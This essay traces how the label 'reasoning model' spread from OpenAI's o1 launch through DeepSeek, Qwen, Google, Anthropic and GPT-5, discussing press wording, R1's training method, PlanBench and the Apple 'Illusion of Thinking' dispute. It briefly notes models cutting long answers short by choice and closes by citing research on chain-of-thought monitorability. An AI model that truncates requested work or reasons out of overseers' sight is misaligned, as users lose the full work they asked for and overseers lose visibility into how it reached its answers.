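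GZERO Media (2024), which covers international politics, was harsher five days later. It asked whether "reasoning" was "simply marketing-speak for more sophisticated pattern-matching", and argued that AI companies use human words to suggest human intelligence in products that are "really, really good guessers". It also quoted Gadjo Sevilla, an analyst at eMarketer, who linked the timing of the release to OpenAI's attempt to raise money at a valuation of around \$150 billion. Sevilla also said that o1 "integrates human-level reasoning", which is an example of the impression the article criticized.

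Semafor passed on a warning that a cognitive scientist had given the Financial Times, that people had made claims about reasoning before.

Kylie Robison, who wrote The Verge's story, objected to how OpenAI presented o1. In a demonstration she watched, the steps the model displayed included phrases such as "I'm curious about" and "Ok, let me see". She wrote that the model "isn't thinking, and it's certainly not human", and asked why it was designed to seem that way. Jerry Tworek, a research lead at OpenAI, replied that the company does not equate a model's thinking with human thinking. He said the interface was meant to show that the model was spending more time on a problem, but added that in some ways the model "feels more human than prior models".

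Tworek's reply is reasonable, but it fits badly with what OpenAI published the same day. In its customer post, OpenAI wrote that the models think through problems "much like a person would", which CNN put in its headline. In its technical post, it compared o1 to a human who thinks for a long time about a difficult question. Any readers who concluded that OpenAI was claiming human-like thought got the idea from the company's own wording.

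OpenAI could easily have met Willison's complaint by defining a reasoning model as one trained to produce a chain of thought. That definition makes no claim about human minds, so it would also have greatly weakened GZERO's objection. It would not settle whether o1 "really" reasons. The test-time results show that the written steps help the model reach correct answers, but a critic can accept that and still call the process pattern-matching.

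### The quotation marks after the launch

The press dropped the quotation marks around "reasoning" slowly and unevenly. TechCrunch's trademark report in November 2024 still used them, calling o1 OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. In December, Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (Goldman, 2024) used them in the headline but not in the first sentence. A New York Times article on o3 was also inconsistent. The version republished in The Star, *OpenAI unveils artificial intelligence that can 'reason' through math and science problems* (2024), has the verb in quotation marks in the headline and opening sentence, but the article later calls o1 "the reasoning system" with no marks around "reasoning" (New York Times, 2024).

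When OpenAI released the full o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, Fortune ran one headline with quotation marks around "reasoning" and another without them the next day. The first was Kahn (2025), *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, on 16 April, and the second was Nusca (2025), *OpenAI’s new reasoning models*, on 17 April. Fortune had not changed its mind overnight. The second article is a newsletter that carries a shortened version of Kahn's story, with the quotation marks still in the story's own heading and first sentence. TechCrunch had dropped the marks from both places in its article, *OpenAI launches a pair of AI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini*.

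Kahn's longer article is more revealing than either Fortune headline. He puts the label in quotation marks when he introduces OpenAI's models, but later uses it without them, calling Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro "a reasoning model" and writing that OpenAI was trying to retake the lead "in reasoning models". This may partly be the habit of putting quotation marks around an unfamiliar term only the first time. But he was now applying the label to a competitor's product and ranking companies within the class, which none of the launch-day headlines had done.

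Doubts about the word "reasoning" continued into 2025. In June, the headline of *With the launch of o3-pro, let's talk* (Edwards, 2025), an article for the technology site Ars Technica, still had the word in quotation marks. Edwards called o3-pro a "simulated reasoning model" and reported that new studies had raised basic questions about what "reasoning" means when people apply it to these systems.

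## How rivals and researchers took up the label, and how OpenAI used it later

Rival companies built models like o1 before they settled on a name for them. On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after the o1 launch, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) announced DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview with the slogan "Unleashing Supercharged Reasoning Power!" DeepSeek claimed "o1-preview-level performance" on two mathematics benchmarks and, like OpenAI, reported that scores rose when the model reasoned for longer. The model had its own name, but an image labelled "DeepSeek R1 Turn On" suggests that users switched it on inside DeepSeek's chatbot.

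DeepSeek did not use the phrase "reasoning model" in this announcement, but journalists did. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* puts it in quotation marks, with the explanation that "the quality of its answers improves with longer thinking processes". This defines the class by the effect of extra test-time compute, so a model whose long chains of thought did not improve its answers would not belong to it.

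Alibaba's Qwen team followed about a week later with QwQ-32B-Preview, which had openly licensed weights. Qwen introduced it as "an experimental research model" focused on "advancing AI reasoning capabilities", and also did not call it a "reasoning model". In *QwQ*, a post of 27 November, Willison (2024) called it "clearly inspired by OpenAI's work on reasoning in o1". Alibaba's cloud business did use OpenAI's term in an undated article, which noted "growing attention on reasoning models" and called QwQ a "reasoning AI model".

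Both Chinese companies showed users the chain of thought that OpenAI hid, so readers could see what kind of program the new name referred to. In one of Qwen's published examples, the model has to add one pair of parentheses to make 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 equal 479. It tries more than a dozen placements that fail, repeating some, before it puts the parentheses around 3 + 4 × 5 + 6. That gives 1 + 2 × 29 × 7 + 72 = 479, and the model then checks the sum again.

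Google preferred the word "thinking". On 19 December 2024 it released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Mode, which it described to developers as "an experimental model that's trained to generate the 'thinking process'". Despite the word "Mode", this was a separate model that developers had to request by its own name, and it lacked built-in tools such as search. Its output had two parts, the thoughts and the response, so "thinking" referred to one part of the output, much as "reasoning tokens" did on OpenAI's bills.

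Outsiders still put Google's model in the same class as o1. Willison (2024), in *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”*, called it Google's first entrant into "the o1-style inference scaling class of models". A day later, Shivam (2024) called it Google's "first reasoning model" in *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, an article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard.

### DeepSeek-R1 and a public training method

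On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released the full DeepSeek-R1, advertising "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1". This was a separate model with free weights, available in DeepSeek's chatbot through a feature called "DeepThink". The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), uses the label in the phrase "long chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning models". However, that wording comes from a January 2026 revision, so it isn't evidence of what DeepSeek called the model at launch.

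The paper probably mattered more to the category than the slogan did, because OpenAI had kept its own method secret. DeepSeek-AI first trained a version called R1-Zero, without any chains of thought written by people. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs. A program rewarded an output for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between two markers ahead of the answer. The training then compared each output's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

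$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose all 16 outputs have the right format and four have the right answer. The four correct ones get a value of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely and the others less likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, the exam OpenAI had used at the o1 launch, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem. Its responses also grew much longer, although the reward did not include length. DeepSeek-AI added further stages of training to produce R1, partly because R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

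After this, other laboratories had a published procedure for training a reasoning model. They could now say that their own models were of the same kind as OpenAI's without guessing at what OpenAI had done.

### Anthropic's "hybrid reasoning model"

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and called it "the first hybrid reasoning model on the market" in its announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. Anthropic adopted OpenAI's label but rejected OpenAI's decision to put reasoning in a separate product.

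Anthropic argued that, just as people use one brain for both quick responses and deep reflection, a company should build reasoning into its leading models rather than offer it as "a separate model entirely", and that a single model would be more seamless for users. It described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as "both an ordinary LLM and a reasoning model in one". Users could have it answer normally or turn on an extended thinking mode, and Anthropic found that prompts worked in much the same way in both. Developers could cap the thinking at any number of tokens up to the output limit of 128,000, trading speed and cost against quality. Anthropic said it had tuned the model somewhat less for competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and more for the tasks businesses bring to language models.

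The analogy is weak, since how brains work doesn't determine how a company should divide up its products. The practical argument is better. OpenAI's customers had to move between GPT-4o and o1-preview, which had very different prices, whereas Anthropic charged \$15 per million output tokens in both modes, thinking included. A 500-token answer with 5,000 tokens of thinking would cost about \$0.08 in output, against \$0.33 for o1-preview. But Anthropic's customers still had to decide when to use the slower mode, though they did so with a switch instead of a menu of models.

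The term "hybrid" also makes sense only to someone who already distinguishes reasoning models from ordinary ones. Anthropic kept that distinction but combined the two kinds in a single model. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model* noted that Claude now generated reasoning tokens like OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI had recently announced a similar unified design.

Google did the same a month later. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025), then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, called the new Gemini models "thinking models" and promised to build thinking "directly into all of our models". Once a company has done that, "thinking" no longer distinguishes any of its models from the others. Kavukcuoglu also described "reasoning" as the ability to analyse information, draw logical conclusions, take account of context and make informed decisions. A model could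 do all of that without writing a chain of thought.

### "Large reasoning model"

By then, researchers had been using a more technical name, "Large Reasoning Model" (LRM), for months. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) introduced the term in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, about a week after the o1 launch. They credited the distinction to OpenAI, quoting its customer post on the "new series of reasoning models" and the counter reset to 1. But OpenAI's technical post had called o1 "a new large language model", so their contrast between LLMs and LRMs was sharper than anything OpenAI had written.

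Valmeekam and colleagues, at Arizona State University, regarded ordinary language models as "approximate retrievers", which produce something close to text they have seen, and thought OpenAI had trained o1 to be "an approximate reasoner". They conceded that o1's architecture was unknown and called their account of how it worked speculation.

They tested the idea with PlanBench, a set of planning problems they had maintained since 2022. In the basic version, Blocksworld, a hand that holds one block at a time must rearrange three to five blocks into a given arrangement. "Mystery Blocksworld" has the same problems in misleading words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and one block "craves" the block beneath it. A third version replaces the words with random strings. The logic never changes, so a system that works from the stated rules should do about equally well on all three. Each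 version had 600 problems, and these are the results for prompts without a worked example:

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | not reported | \$0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not reported | not reported |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | not reported | \$3.69 |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% | \$42.12 |

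On plain Blocksworld, o1-mini did worse than Llama, an ordinary language model from Meta, so a high score there does not distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones. But on Mystery Blocksworld, none of the ten ordinary models reached 5%, even with a worked example, and both o1 models scored far above that. That gap is fairly good evidence that the new label described a real difference in behaviour.

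It is weaker evidence for the theory. o1-preview's score fell by 45 percentage points when only the vocabulary changed, which suggests that the model still relied heavily on familiar wording. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also altered 100 problems to make them impossible. o1-preview recognised 27 of these as impossible and produced a full plan, which was bound to be wrong, for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in the three main sets, taking about a quarter of a second on each. The researchers concluded that o1's gains were not "general or robust", but they kept the word "reasoning" in their name for the model.

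The same group repeated the distinction a month later in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). The trade press was using the term by 4 December, when ETCentric compared QwQ with "competing large reasoning models (LRMs)" in *Qwen with Questions* (2024).

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple questioned how well these models reason. They tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255. A simulator checked every move, and the researchers collected 25 attempts per model at each size.

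The researchers compared models with and without a chain of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its two modes. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to around zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The models failed at roughly the same puzzle size even when they only had to carry out the method.

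Lawsen (2025) wrote the main reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. The clearest error Lawsen found was in River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the models had scored zero for not solving it. This invalidates those cases, but not the whole River Crossing result, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists.

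Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting long answers short rather than failing to reason. At about 10 tokens a move, the 255-move solution for 8 disks takes some 2,550 tokens, and Claude's limit was 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limits and suggested that models stopped early by choice, citing one output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote it with very high accuracy, though Lawsen acknowledged having run too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a standard textbook exercise, and writing it is a different task from listing 255 moves without a mistake.

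Slips may explain much of the collapse. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it will get all 2,550 tokens of the 8-disk solution right in only about 8% of attempts. Results from *BeyondBench* (2025) fit this explanation. Ordinary models tended to go wrong in the first few steps, whereas reasoning models set the problem up correctly and carried out many steps before making an error. In a case study of the 7-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves, the difficulty was keeping track of the disks over a long chain of thought. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and those available in late 2026 may fail at different points or not at all.

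Whether failing to carry out a long procedure is a failure of *reasoning* depends on what the word means, which the experiments can't settle. The dispute did little to weaken the label, however. Shojaee and colleagues put "think" in quotation marks but used "Large Reasoning Models" as the ordinary name for products from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google. Lawsen, who disputed their conclusions, used it for the same group.

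### Reasoning under the GPT name

OpenAI kept its reasoning models in a separate series for eleven months. It announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024 and released it in full alongside o4-mini in April 2025. The amount of reasoning was already adjustable in this series, and Shojaee and colleagues tested o3-mini at medium and high settings. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which combined fast answers and reasoning under the GPT name. OpenAI had promised at o1's launch to continue the GPT series, and it did so by adding the ability that had been the reason for a separate series.

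Developers can almost switch off GPT-5's reasoning, the defining feature of a reasoning model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a "minimal" effort setting at which GPT-5 writes few or no reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 had similar controls. Turning reasoning up from the minimum raised GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and by 50.3% on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. Part of the FRAMES gain probably came from GPT-5 attempting more questions, since it had declined to answer 75% of them at minimal effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, made up more facts with thinking on.

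The label is now ambiguous, because it can refer to how OpenAI trained a model or to whether the model writes a chain of thought before a given answer. GPT-5 at minimal effort fits the first meaning but often not the second.

Google still uses its own term, "a thinking model", in a developer guide whose sample code uses Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says the thinking process is "enabled by default". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra keeps the GPT name and has effort as a setting. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (both 2026). Even a model that writes no chain of thought may do some of the same reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought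 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.
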